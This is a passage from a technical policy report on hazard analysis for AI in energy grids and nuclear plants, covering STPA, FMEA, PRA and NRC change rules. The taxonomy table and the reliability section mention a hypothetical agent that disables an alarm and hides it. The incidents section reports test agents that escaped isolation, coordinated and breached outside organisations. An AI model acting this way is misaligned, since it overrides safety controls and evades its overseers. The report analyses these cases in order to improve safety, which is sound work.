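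CESER separated out the supply chain, which drew attention to a problem that a utility's security staff cannot solve alone because the product already contains the flaw when it arrives. CESER promised an updated assessment by the end of 2024 but does not appear to have published one.

The table applies both taxonomies to the same six cases.

| Case | S. 4664 | CESER |
|---|---|---|
| A tool rates a worn cooling pump as sound | Item 9 at most | Unintended failure |
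| A chatbot gives a stranger accurate weapons information | Items 1, 2 and 3 | Hostile use, but only if it threatens energy infrastructure |
| An intruder alters the data that a forecaster reads | Item 8 | Attack on the AI |
| A supplier's update contains malicious code | Item 8 or 9 | Compromised supply chain |
| An agent switches off an alarm to finish its task | Item 7, and item 6 if it hides this | Unintended failure |
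| Operators stop checking a tool because it is usually right | Item 9 at most | Unintended failure at most |

CESER's categories describe how a deployed system goes wrong, so they fit the pump case well. They are much less useful for a model that nobody has connected to anything, and a leaked warhead detail may have nothing to do with energy infrastructure. "Unintended failure" is also very broad, covering both the tool that misjudges the pump and the agent that switches off an alarm. S. 4664 separates these two cases, which need different fixes. An engineer would give the pump tool better data but remove the agent's access to alarms.

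Neither taxonomy deals well with the last row of the table, where the tool has not changed and the harm comes from how people have come to use it. Neither mentions market manipulation. On 19 November 2026, FERC's enforcement office published its first guidance on AI in energy trading, and Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026) describes manipulation as its main concern. FERC holds the company responsible even when the AI tool chose the trades, and recommends that companies regularly audit AI-generated strategies and test them against past data. Mondaq adds that the algorithms of competing generators might coordinate without anyone intending it. Analysts could classify such risks under item 3 as an economic threat, or under unintended failure, but only if they had already thought of them.

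A programme could use both taxonomies by labelling each hazard with its cause in CESER's terms, the model ability involved (if any), and the physical or security consequence. The worn pump would be labelled "unintended failure; no special ability; loss of backup cooling". The consequence label matters most for the graded approach, but neither taxonomy supplies it.

### Newer official guidance

In November 2024, DHS published a framework of roles and responsibilities for AI in infrastructure, organised around what GovTech calls three core risk areas. Breaking Agent's *DHS issues cross-sector AI roles framework for critical infrastructure* lists the same three categories that CISA had used earlier, with no separate category for the supply chain.

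The standards institute NIST is preparing a more detailed "profile" that adapts its general AI Risk Management Framework to critical infrastructure. So far it has published only a plan, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), which lists eight kinds of system with features that would make them more trustworthy. For example, plant monitoring systems should resist hostile inputs, and staff should watch for conditions outside the range in which engineers have verified the systems. Optimisation systems should degrade gradually in bad conditions and alert a supervisor. Each feature implies a hazard, such as a monitoring system that keeps giving confident readings outside its verified range, but the note does not list the hazards. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the institute is also revising the general framework, so the profile will adapt a text that is about to change.

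NIST's plan to reconcile terms from AI, cybersecurity and infrastructure would meet a real need. Participants in the Georgetown workshop said organisations were often unsure how to apply NIST's AI framework alongside its cybersecurity framework. One participant described AI risk as a "hot potato" that executives pass to one another. If one department classifies a hazard as "AI safety" and another classifies it as "cybersecurity", neither may record it.

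DOE's main research programme on the subject is AI-FORTS, which CESER launched in 2024. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure* lists its three priorities as protecting energy infrastructure from threats that use AI, using AI for cyber defence, and protecting the AI tools that energy companies deploy. These priorities put less weight on unintended failure than CESER's own four categories do. One project has produced a tool that DOE says detects and locates cyber threats with 95 percent accuracy. Its errors are unintended failures, and they could leave an intruder unnoticed. A related project, STAISYS, may help because it tests AI tools in simulated energy systems, where ordinary errors should also show up.

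British guidance describes physical consequences more concretely. The *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation* from Ofgem, the energy regulator, warns that poorly implemented automation could damage a device and connected systems. Its examples include an inappropriate shutdown cascading through the network and autonomous drones crashing into infrastructure. Engineers can start an analysis more easily from events like these than from a heading such as "unintended failure".

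### Failure modes and effects analysis

A taxonomy helps people sort hazards they have already found. Engineers find hazards with structured methods, and one of the most common is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Analysts list a system's components, write down each way a component can fail, and trace the effect on the whole system. They repeat the analysis as the design changes.

Take a fictional AI assistant that recommends generator schedules to the operators of a regional grid. Part of its FMEA might look like this:

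| Component | Failure mode | Effect | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand data feed | Stops updating | The assistant plans from old figures | The time stamp on the data |
| Table of line limits | Contains winter limits in summer, when hot lines can carry less | The schedule overloads a line | A comparison with the engineers' own table |
| Forecasting model | Underestimates demand in extreme cold | Too few generators start | Meter readings, but only afterwards |
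| Display | Cuts off the end of a long list | Operators miss a recommendation | The operators' own checks |

In a common version, analysts rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for frequency and for how hard it is to detect. They multiply the ratings to get a "risk priority number" and deal with the highest numbers first. Suppose they rate the wrong line limits at 9 for severity, 2 for frequency and 3 for detection, which gives 9 × 2 × 3 = 54. They rate the display fault at 4, 5 and 4, which gives 80. The display fault comes first, even though the wrong line limits could black out a city. The ratings are only rankings and their product has no physical meaning, so careful analysts review every severe failure whatever its number.

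FMEA works well for parts with a few known ways of failing, such as a valve that can stick open, stick closed or leak. A trained model is harder to list this way because it can be wrong in a different way for every unusual input, without any part of it breaking. FMEA also examines components one at a time. Suppose the assistant correctly recommends at 13:00 that a power station should run at full output, and a nearby line fails at 13:20. At 13:25 an operator who has been busy with another problem accepts the recommendation, which is still on the screen, and overloads the remaining line. The table above has no row for this accident because the data feed, the model and the display all worked as designed.

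### STPA and the scheduling assistant

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, can find that kind of accident. Its users treat safety as a control problem and look for ways people and machines could fail to keep a system within safe limits, even if nothing breaks. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages, in which analysts define the losses and hazards, map who controls what, find the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out what might cause them.

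**Losses and hazards.** A loss is any harm, damage or cost that the people concerned find unacceptable. For the grid they might choose these:

- L1: people die or suffer injury
- L2: customers lose power
- L3: equipment suffers damage
- L4: customers pay far more than necessary.

A hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. *E-LENS* (2025) explains this with three kinds of state: safe states, hazard states in which no loss has happened yet, and loss states. A grid without enough reserve is in a hazard state even though every light is on. This is stricter than everyday engineering usage, in which a bad forecast might itself count as a hazard. In STPA it is only a possible cause. The analysts might settle on three hazards:

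- H1: available generation does not cover demand plus the loss of the largest generator (leads to L1, L2)
- H2: a line carries more power than its limit (L1, L2, L3)
- H3: expensive generators run when the grid does not need them (L4).

They then restate each hazard as a rule, or constraint, that prevents it. For H1, available generation must always cover demand plus the loss of the largest generator. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to frontier models, adds a second constraint for when the first one fails. In its example, a model's safeguards must always match its capabilities. If they fall behind, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The grid's second constraint would be that if generation falls short, the control room must detect the shortfall and restore the margin within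 a set time.

**The control loop.** Next, the analysts map the commands and the information that comes back:

1. The assistant recommends a schedule to the operators.
2. The operators accept, change or reject it and send instructions to the power stations.
3. Station staff start the generators and set their output.
4. Meters send readings of output, line flows and grid frequency to the control room and the assistant.
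5. Engineers set the limits that the assistant must respect, and the supplier updates its model.

The operators rely on a picture of the grid built from their screens, telephone calls and experience, while the assistant relies on one built from its data. Many accidents begin when one of these pictures no longer matches the grid.

**Unsafe recommendations.** STPA users check whether each control action could be missing, wrong, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applied for the wrong length of time. Suppose demand will peak at 10,000 megawatts (MW) at 18:00 and the largest generator produces 800 MW, so the grid needs 10,800 MW available. Operators have arranged 10,500 MW, and a 400 MW gas-fired station needs four hours to start. The assistant should recommend starting it by 14:00.

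| Type | Unsafe recommendation | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The assistant does not recommend the gas station. If the largest generator fails at 18:00, 9,700 MW remains and the grid is 300 MW short. | H1 |
| Wrong | The assistant recommends a different station, whose power must cross a line that is already near its limit. | H2 |
| Late | The assistant recommends the gas station at 16:00, so it is ready at 20:00, two hours after the peak. | H1 |
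| Kept too long | A recommendation for full output stays on the screen after a nearby line has failed. | H2 |

The analysts would do the same for the operators' instructions, the engineers' limits and the supplier's updates. Even this small example has five or more control actions, so there are at least twenty entries to consider.

**Causes.** In the last stage, the analysts ask what could cause each unsafe action. The assistant might fail to recommend the gas station because its database lists a 500 MW station as available when it is still under repair. The station's staff telephoned the control room about the delay, but nobody updated the database. The operators know that 10,500 MW is available, while the assistant calculates from 11,000 MW and finds no shortage. An intruder who changed the same database entry would produce the same result, so one safeguard, such as an independent check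 of which stations are available, could help against both error and attack.

A missing recommendation can also develop slowly. Suppose the supplier retrains the assistant on the recommendations that operators accept. Operators usually reject expensive start-ups on mild days, when the grid can do without them. The assistant then recommends fewer start-ups, including on the cold days when the grid needs them. This produces H1 even though the operators made reasonable choices and the training worked as designed.

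A wrong recommendation might follow an update. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a supplier can change how an AI tool behaves without altering the baseline configuration that a utility records under NERC's standard CIP-010. The utility's change review may then miss the update. A late recommendation might come from a calculation that takes longer on complicated days, when time is often short. The stale recommendation occurs because news of a line failure goes to the operators' alarm screen but does not cancel recommendations the assistant has already made.

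The analysts derive a requirement from each cause. For example, every recommendation should expire after a fixed time, and any line failure should cancel it immediately. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) notes that users can trace each requirement back to a hazard and a loss. If an engineer later wants to remove the expiry time because operators find it annoying, they can see that it protects against an overloaded line and a blackout. Whether such measures are enough to approve the assistant is a separate decision.

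### Hazards that arise between components

Several incidents in 2026 involved hazards of this kind. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three outside organisations by its own models during misconfigured tests. A checklist that examined one agent at a time could have missed the communication between agents, and a test of the model alone could not have revealed a badly configured test environment. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, but the company did not find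 out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. In STPA terms, the command to stop came too late because the people who could give it did not get the necessary feedback in time. The voluntary practices that NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA have since issued address part of this problem. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, developers should watch for unexpected activity and confirm that they have contained an incident before agents resume work.

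### How well the methods work on AI

Researchers have applied both methods to AI, but there is little evidence that either finds more hazards than the other. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) explains that engineers use FMEA to make a system more reliable by finding failures, whereas they use STPA to look for unsafe states, without focusing on failures or likelihood. A very reliable assistant can still be unsafe if it pursues the wrong goal. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied both methods to the development of image-generating AI, but its case study covered social and ethical risks, which are quite different from risks such as an overloaded power line.

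Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis "may" miss. To show that it does, researchers would have to give several teams the same AI system, assign them different methods, and compare their findings with each other and, ideally, with later incidents. Mylius also cites a pilot study at Google, where two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects and judged that catching them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, although the study concerned conventional software and the engineers made that judgement with hindsight.

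Standard STPA may also treat the AI model as a single component. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes DeepSTPA, a version that adds the layers inside the model and the stages of its development, such as collecting and preparing the training data. Its demonstrations include an automatic emergency braking system for cars. For the scheduling assistant, an analyst could use it to ask who left the coldest days out of the training data. The extra detail makes an already long analysis longer, and a utility with one computer specialist could hardly finish it.

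Language models might reduce the work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework* proposes using them for the repetitive parts of STPA and to keep its many documents consistent, and Mylius expects that they could take over more of the analysis. But if the scheduling assistant and the program that drafts its hazard analysis use the same underlying model, both may overlook the same things. An engineer who knows the control room would still need to look for hazards missing from the draft.

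## Estimating AI risk with the methods of nuclear safety

Nuclear regulators and operators rank the hazards that engineers identify by estimating how often each chain of failures could happen and how bad the result would be. These estimates help them decide how reliable a piece of equipment must be, how much analysis must support it, and whether its owner may change it without prior approval. Most of this process works for an AI tool, but it also requires an estimate of how often the tool fails. No method existed for calculating that rate, according to *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC).

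### Event trees, fault trees and the NRC's goals

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces large-scale PRA to the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975. Analysts still use the study's two main tools, the event tree and the fault tree.

An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens next. It branches at each safeguard, which either works or fails. The analyst gives every branch a probability and multiplies along each path to find how often the plant would reach each outcome.

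A fault tree starts from an unwanted result, such as "the backup pump does not start", and works back to the causes. Causes joined by an AND gate must all occur to produce the result, while any one of the causes joined by an OR gate is enough. The analyst can use the finished tree to find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that lead to the result. A cut set with a single member deserves immediate attention because that failure alone produces the result. In a full PRA, fault trees usually supply the probabilities for the branches of the event trees.

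Engineers most often quote core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that seriously damage the fuel. Large early release frequency counts only the accidents that let a large amount of radioactive material escape before people nearby have had time to leave.

The NRC's 1986 policy statement set safety goals in terms of harm to people. For someone living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. Accidents kill about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year on the figures the NRC used, so the goal works out to 5 in 10 million a year. The NRC set a similar goal of 0.1 percent for fatal cancers. Checking either goal directly requires modeling weather, evacuation and radiation doses, so NRC staff usually work with two simpler targets, a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000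 per reactor-year and a large early release frequency of 1 in 100,000. A fleet of 100 reactors that just met the core damage target would have a core damage accident about once a century.

These are goals, not legal limits, but they affect decisions. When a plant's owner uses PRA to support a change to its licence, NRC guidance treats an increase in core damage frequency of less than 1 in a million per year as very small. NRC staff would not normally consider an increase of more than 1 in 100,000 per year.

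### An event tree with an AI monitor

In a hypothetical plant, a certain cooling fault occurs 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. An AI monitor misses the fault 2 times in 100. A conventional alarm, which sounds when a temperature passes a fixed limit, fails 1 time in 1,000. If the monitor and the alarm fail independently, the event tree has four endings.

| AI monitor | Alarm | Calculation | Frequency per year |
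|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the fault | Works | 0.1 × 0.98 × 0.999 | 0.097902 |
| Detects the fault | Fails | 0.1 × 0.98 × 0.001 | 0.000098 |
| Misses the fault | Works | 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.999 | 0.001998 |
| Misses the fault | Fails | 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.001 | 0.000002 |

The frequencies add up to 0.1, as they should. The last row is the only one in which the control room gets no warning, and that happens on average once in 500,000 years.

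Now suppose both devices read the same temperature data, which are sometimes corrupt, so the alarm fails in half the cases where the AI does. The frequency in the last row becomes 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.001, or once in 1,000 years. This is 500 times higher than before, even though the AI is no less accurate.

The analyst also has to correct the alarm's failure rate. If the alarm fails in half of the faults that the AI misses, it fails in at least 1 percent of all faults, ten times the rate in its specification. A manufacturer who tested the alarm with good data would not have seen this higher rate. If the alarm failed only 1 time in 1,000 in service, then in the worst case every failure would coincide with a miss by the AI. The frequency would then be 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, which is 50 times the figure that assumes independent failures, instead of 500 times.

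Before the AI monitor was installed, the plant had only the alarm, which ran on its own sensor, and the control room would miss a fault 0.0001 times a year. Adding an independent AI monitor makes missed faults fifty times rarer. But if the engineers moved the alarm onto the AI's data feed when they installed the monitor, the control room would miss faults ten times as often as it did without AI.

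After a missed fault, other protections can still prevent core damage. If those fail 1 time in 100, the sequence contributes 0.00001 core damage accidents a year with shared data and 0.00000002 without. The first figure is a tenth of the NRC's 1 in 10,000 benchmark, and a full PRA contains many such sequences.

A fault tree for "no warning reaches the control room" would show the same problem without any numbers. If the AI and the alarm use separate sensors, the smallest cut set has two members, a miss by the AI and a failure of the alarm, but if they share a feed, "corrupt temperature data" is a cut set by itself. Analysts can use decades of failure records to estimate how often one cause disables several pumps or diesel generators. No comparable records exist for AI tools in nuclear plants, so the 0.5 in the example is much harder to estimate than the 0.02, although it matters more.

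### Safety classification and DOE's safety basis

Regulators assign equipment to classes that determine how strict its requirements are. In existing American plants, equipment is "safety-related" if the plant relies on it to keep the coolant in, shut the reactor down or limit a release during certain accidents considered in the plant's design. Such equipment must meet the strictest rules on design, manufacture and testing. An AI monitor that only gives advice would not normally be safety-related, but the alarm might be. According to the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, an AI tool's class should depend partly on whether it can introduce a fault, whether it can miss an existing one, and whether anyone can verify its output by other means. Even a tool in a low class can raise the risk. For example, if an AI tool cuts turbine maintenance too far, the reactor may shut down suddenly more often, which would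 raise the 0.1 at the start of the tree and every frequency after it.

PRA affects classification more in new designs. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that PRA largely complements other rules under the NRC's older licensing routes, but it is central to classification under Part 53, a voluntary route for commercial reactors that the NRC affirmed in March 2026. An optimistic figure for an AI tool could therefore lower the class of the equipment around it. In the example, a plant with no AI monitor and a dead alarm would miss 0.1 faults a year. If the designer counts on the AI, this number falls to 0.002. The alarm then looks fifty times less important, so the designer could argue for buying a cheaper one.

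Under 10 CFR 830, DOE's nuclear safety rule, the contractor that runs a facility first compares the amount of radioactive material there with a set of thresholds and assigns the facility to a hazard category, from 1 (possible harm beyond the site) to 3 (harm only near the work itself). Any facility in these categories needs a documented safety analysis, which DOE must approve. The contractor identifies the hazards, analyzes normal operation and possible accidents, and derives the controls that keep people safe. The analysis and the controls together form the facility's "safety basis".

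Analysts first calculate the consequences of each accident assuming that no controls work. If a person at the site boundary could receive a dose approaching 25 rem, about eighty years of natural background radiation, the contractor must provide "safety-class" controls, DOE's most demanding kind.

An AI tool gets no credit in that first calculation. A contractor could therefore add an AI fire detector to a plutonium building without knowing its failure probability, provided the other controls were sufficient without it. The trouble begins when a tool can break one of the assumptions in the analysis. Suppose that a scheduling tool plans the movement of containers between rooms, and the analysis assumes that no room ever holds more than a fixed quantity of plutonium. One bad schedule could put the building outside its safety basis, although the tool has no safety function. (The weapons laboratories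 judge warheads themselves by a separate method based on performance margins.)

DOE contractors also have to screen changes. They need DOE's approval for a change that could make an analysed accident more likely or more harmful, or create a new type of accident.

### Changing a plant without asking first

The NRC's test for power plants is 10 CFR 50.59. According to eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the owner needs a licence amendment before making a change that would do any of eight things, which fall into four groups:

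- cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident in the plant's safety report, in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions, or in the consequences of either
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material
- depart from an analysis method that the safety report uses.

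The owner also needs an amendment if the change affects the technical specifications in the licence. Otherwise, the owner writes an evaluation, keeps it on file and makes the change.

Moving the alarm onto the shared feed would clearly fail this test if the alarm is important to safety. Its chance of failure would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 11 in 1,000, and industry guidance that the NRC endorses sets the limit at a doubling. The design would also fail on qualitative grounds. While drafting the current version of the rule, NRC staff wrote that a change is more than minimal if it invalidates requirements for redundancy, diversity or separation. This criterion is useful for AI because an engineer can see that two devices share a data feed without knowing how often either one fails.

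Other AI tools could fall outside the rule. It covers changes that affect a "design function", the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function works. A program that reads pump data and advises the maintenance department may not formally affect any of these. The rule does apply to changes in the operator actions and response times that the safety report assumes, so it would cover a tool that slows operators down, but someone would have to measure the delay. The owner has to report changes to the NRC only once every 24 months, and a brief description of each is enough. If a supplier updates its model monthly, the model could change 24 times between reports.

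AI can also be part of the safety calculations themselves. The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) mentions combining predictive analytics with dynamic risk assessment, which tracks a plant's risk as conditions change. A plant owner would normally need the NRC's approval before replacing an analysis method in the safety report with a trained model.

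The NRC wants to relax both parts of the test. A July 2026 proposal would let owners use core damage frequency and large early release frequency to show that an increase is no more than minimal. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, owners would still have to consider defence in depth and safety margins. They could also change some analysis methods without prior approval if they used an NRC-approved programme for verifying and validating models and measuring their uncertainty. The NRC would then review the programme instead of each model. The comment period ended on 31 August (Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026)). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commissioners to take up a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027.

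This is reasonable for a pump or a valve, because PRA makes it easier to separate important changes from trivial ones. But for an AI tool, the owner would have to enter a failure probability that the NRC's 2024 paper described as impossible to calculate. An owner who entered 0.02 and assumed independence could show a negligible increase in risk, regardless of the wiring.

Reviewing a programme instead of a model also takes experienced reviewers. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC has lost an unusually high number of staff, and that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people.

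Nuclear regulators have faced a similar problem with ordinary software, which does not wear out and has no natural failure rate. They responded by judging the likelihood of failure from the simplicity of the design, the quality of the development process and the product's record in service. In November 2026 the NRC proposed to revise its guidance on this approach. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that the draft clarifies that these qualitative assessments are meant to address common-cause failure in software. The draft also removes wording that owners had read as a ban on using 50.59 for digital changes to the systems that shut a reactor down or start its emergency equipment. The notice concerns digital upgrades in general. A large neural network would do badly on simplicity and, for now, on its record in nuclear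 service, so AI suppliers could not easily use a qualitative assessment in place of a failure rate.

### How many tests a claim needs

The most direct way to find a failure probability is to test the tool many times and count the failures. Let *p* be the chance that the tool fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that it passes all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose it does pass them all. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect record would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening:

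(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

To support a claim of 1 failure in 10,000, the tool must therefore pass about 30,000 trials without failing. If it fails once, it needs about 47,000 trials in total. A claim of 1 in 50, like the one for the AI monitor, takes about 150 trials without a failure, and a claim of 1 in 10 takes about 30.

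Real faults are too rare to provide the larger numbers of cases. If 100 reactors each had the cooling fault once a decade, they would produce ten cases a year, and collecting 30,000 would take 3,000 years. Developers of automated driving face the same problem. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that estimating the failure rates of reliable components accurately takes a lot of data, and that engineers must state the uncertainty when they have less. A nuclear operator would have to rely mostly on simulated faults, and would then need evidence that the simulator resembles the plant.

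The trials must also be independent. A sensor that takes a reading every second produces 30,000 readings in just over eight hours, but if they all come from one failing pump, they are closer to one trial than to 30,000.

**Changing conditions.** A tool might fail once in 100,000 cases in ordinary weather but once in 10 in extreme cold. A supplier who tests it 30,000 times in ordinary weather has about a 74 percent chance of seeing no failures, and would then claim a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If extreme cold accounts for 1 percent of real use, the true rate is about 1 in 1,000. The supplier's arithmetic is correct, but the trials left out the extreme cold in which the plant sometimes uses the tool.

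**Updates.** The result applies only to the version that the supplier tested. After an update, it is usually unclear how much of the old evidence still applies. Repeating the same 30,000 cases does not fully solve this, because a supplier who adjusts the model until it passes will make it good at those cases but not necessarily at others. If many plants install the same flawed update in the same week, they will all have the same fault, which a PRA for a single plant would not show.

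An attacker chooses inputs deliberately. If a tool fails on 1 input in 10,000, an attacker who finds that input can make the tool fail at will. The attacker can also time the failure to coincide with a cooling fault, or cause both, so the analyst can no longer multiply their probabilities as if the two events were unrelated.

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC go further and argue that most AI systems are so complex that testing alone cannot give any significant assurance of safety. That seems too sweeping. The 3/*n* rule makes no assumption about what is inside the tool, so complexity alone does not invalidate it. Complexity matters because engineers who cannot see how a tool works cannot tell which conditions the trials need to cover. A few dozen well-chosen trials could be quite informative if the tool is narrow, the plant is stable and the claimed failure rate is 1 in 10. But the regulators are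 right in practice about a language model that accepts any question and has a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

### Proposals for the missing number

One proposal is to put the AI component in a fault tree and state the assumptions. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for an emergency braking system that looks for a sign in a series of camera images. It treats each missed image as a random failure with a constant probability, and calculates how often the system would miss the sign in too many images to confirm it. With invented figures, if the detector misses 1 image in 10 and needs to find the sign in only one of three, it misses all three 1 time in 1,000. But if the sun shines into the camera, it may spoil all three images, and the probability of missing the sign is then closer to 1 in 10. The paper identifies consistent failure by the detector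 as part of the worst case. Its method turns a measured error rate into a failure probability for the system only if the errors behave like random ones, so it does not really answer the regulators' objection.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) borrows the qualities that nuclear engineers look for and applies them to AI agents, but it does not offer a single probability. Agents should behave the same way when they repeat a task, fail in ways that engineers understand and can bound, and limit the harm when they fail. Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in these qualities. For example, both might complete 98 percent of their tasks, but one always stops and reports an error when it fails, while the other occasionally disconnects an alarm.

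Another option is to assume that the AI fails. The joint regulators' paper recommends that designers make sure the plant can tolerate the failure, or that a more robust system can deal with it. In the event tree, the analyst sets the AI's chance of missing the fault to 1, which gives 0.1 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 a year. If that figure is acceptable, the analyst doesn't need to estimate how reliable the AI is. The plant gets no safety credit for the tool, but the tool may still save money or catch faults earlier.

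However, the assumption has to cover bad advice from the AI as well as a failure to warn. Suppose the AI misses the fault, the alarm sounds correctly, and operators who trust the AI dismiss the alarm 1 time in 20. That adds roughly 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0001 a year, fifty times the original figure for no warning. If the analyst assumes that the AI always misses the fault, the figure rises to 0.005 a year. Engineers can reduce this kind of risk by using simpler, conventional equipment to restrict the AI tool so that every output it can produce is safe. The analyst then has to justify only the conventional equipment.

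*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating risk in bands, for example one for each factor of ten, instead of as precise probabilities. Assessors record in writing the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. They work forward from what an AI system can do and backward from possible harms, and a workbook combines their estimates in a report card. The framework is for general-purpose AI and its effects on society, not for specialised uses such as monitoring a cooling system.

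Bands can still show which uncertainty about the monitor to reduce first. Suppose engineers agree only that the AI misses between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 faults, and that the chance of the alarm failing at the same time is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2. The frequency of no warning is then between 0.000001 and 0.005 a year. That range is too wide to justify an approval, but uncertainty about the link between the AI and the alarm widens it by a factor of 500, compared with a factor of 10 for the AI's accuracy. The engineers should therefore trace the data cables before they pay for another round of accuracy tests.

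Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects, represent such links more directly because the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. In the example, "corrupt data" would be one cause with arrows to both the AI and the alarm. Analysts could update the estimate after each test or incident. Jackson and colleagues see modeling these links as an advantage over simpler models that treat events as independent. They also report that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities.

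Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. They call the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues robust and defensible, though Wisakanto also co-wrote Jackson's paper. Unlike the forecasts for pumps and valves, neither the framework nor the networks have a record of predictions that can be checked against real accidents.

### How far to carry the methods over

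The history of the Reactor Safety Study supports using PRA even when its numbers are poor. In 1978 an expert review found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. The accident at Three Mile Island two months later involved a small leak through a stuck valve and mistakes by operators. The study had ranked small leaks and human error among the main sources of risk when regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks, so its ranking would have helped despite its unreliable absolute frequencies.

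AI analysts could benefit in the same way. To draw the tree, an analyst has to ask what the monitor and the alarm share, what the operators will do when the two disagree, and what happens if the tool is wrong. An operator who bases a decision on "the model is 98 percent accurate" is also relying on a probability, but hasn't examined these questions.

The main objection to using classical PRA for AI is that engineers must know in advance how a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that the method is a poor fit for language models in open-ended settings, because nobody can follow the models' reasoning and their errors can look like good answers. Wisakanto and colleagues add that engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can a power system. They also argue that an advanced AI system might, on its own, find new ways to fail, and they compare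 the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

This objection is strong for agents and for models that a supplier can change remotely. It is much weaker for a monitor that the plant has frozen at one version, connected to a fixed set of sensors and restricted to showing messages. The monitor's internal logic is still obscure, but its output can affect the plant only through a message that is right, wrong, late or missing. An analyst can put those four cases into an event tree and give the tool little or no credit for being right.

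A more practical worry is that people will stop questioning a number once it is in an official calculation. Under the NRC's proposed change to 50.59, an unsupported 0.02 could determine whether anyone outside the plant reviews an AI tool before the owner installs it. The NRC could guard against this by requiring owners to assume that the AI fails unless they have representative tests of the version in use. It could also require them to show that the AI shares no data or equipment with the protections behind it.

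None of this gives a frequency for deliberate attack. Nuclear regulators do not usually estimate one for human saboteurs either. They specify the size, weapons and skills of an attacking force, assume that it attacks, and check whether the plant's defences hold. Engineers could treat an intruder who corrupts the monitor's data the same way, by assuming that the intruder succeeds and checking which protections remain. This is harder for a frontier model that might help someone obtain a weapon, because the attacker could be almost anyone with access to the model, and there may be no plant whose defences an inspector could check.

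## AI in civil nuclear power plants and their regulation

Most AI tools in civil nuclear power plants advise people rather than control equipment. In its 2025 report on deployment, the IAEA described most proposed applications as still in pilot phases, though a few are already in regular use. The report leaves safety and security to a separate publication, and its recommendations are the opinions of experts, not a consensus of member countries. It is therefore more useful for learning what plants are trying than for understanding what happens when a tool is wrong.

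### What the tools do and what an error could affect

A nuclear plant keeps decades of drawings, procedures and repair records, often in separate databases that staff can search only by keyword. In late 2024, Pacific Gas & Electric announced that its Diablo Canyon plant in California would install Neutron Enterprise, Atomic Canyon's AI tool for finding and summarising such documents. Agendas on the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* page list similar projects, including a search tool at the reactor developer TerraPower and an industry-wide "virtual assistant" from the Electric Power Research Institute. These tools can cause harm without controlling any equipment. If a search returns an outdated procedure, a technician may set a valve to the wrong position because nothing on the screen shows that a newer version exists.

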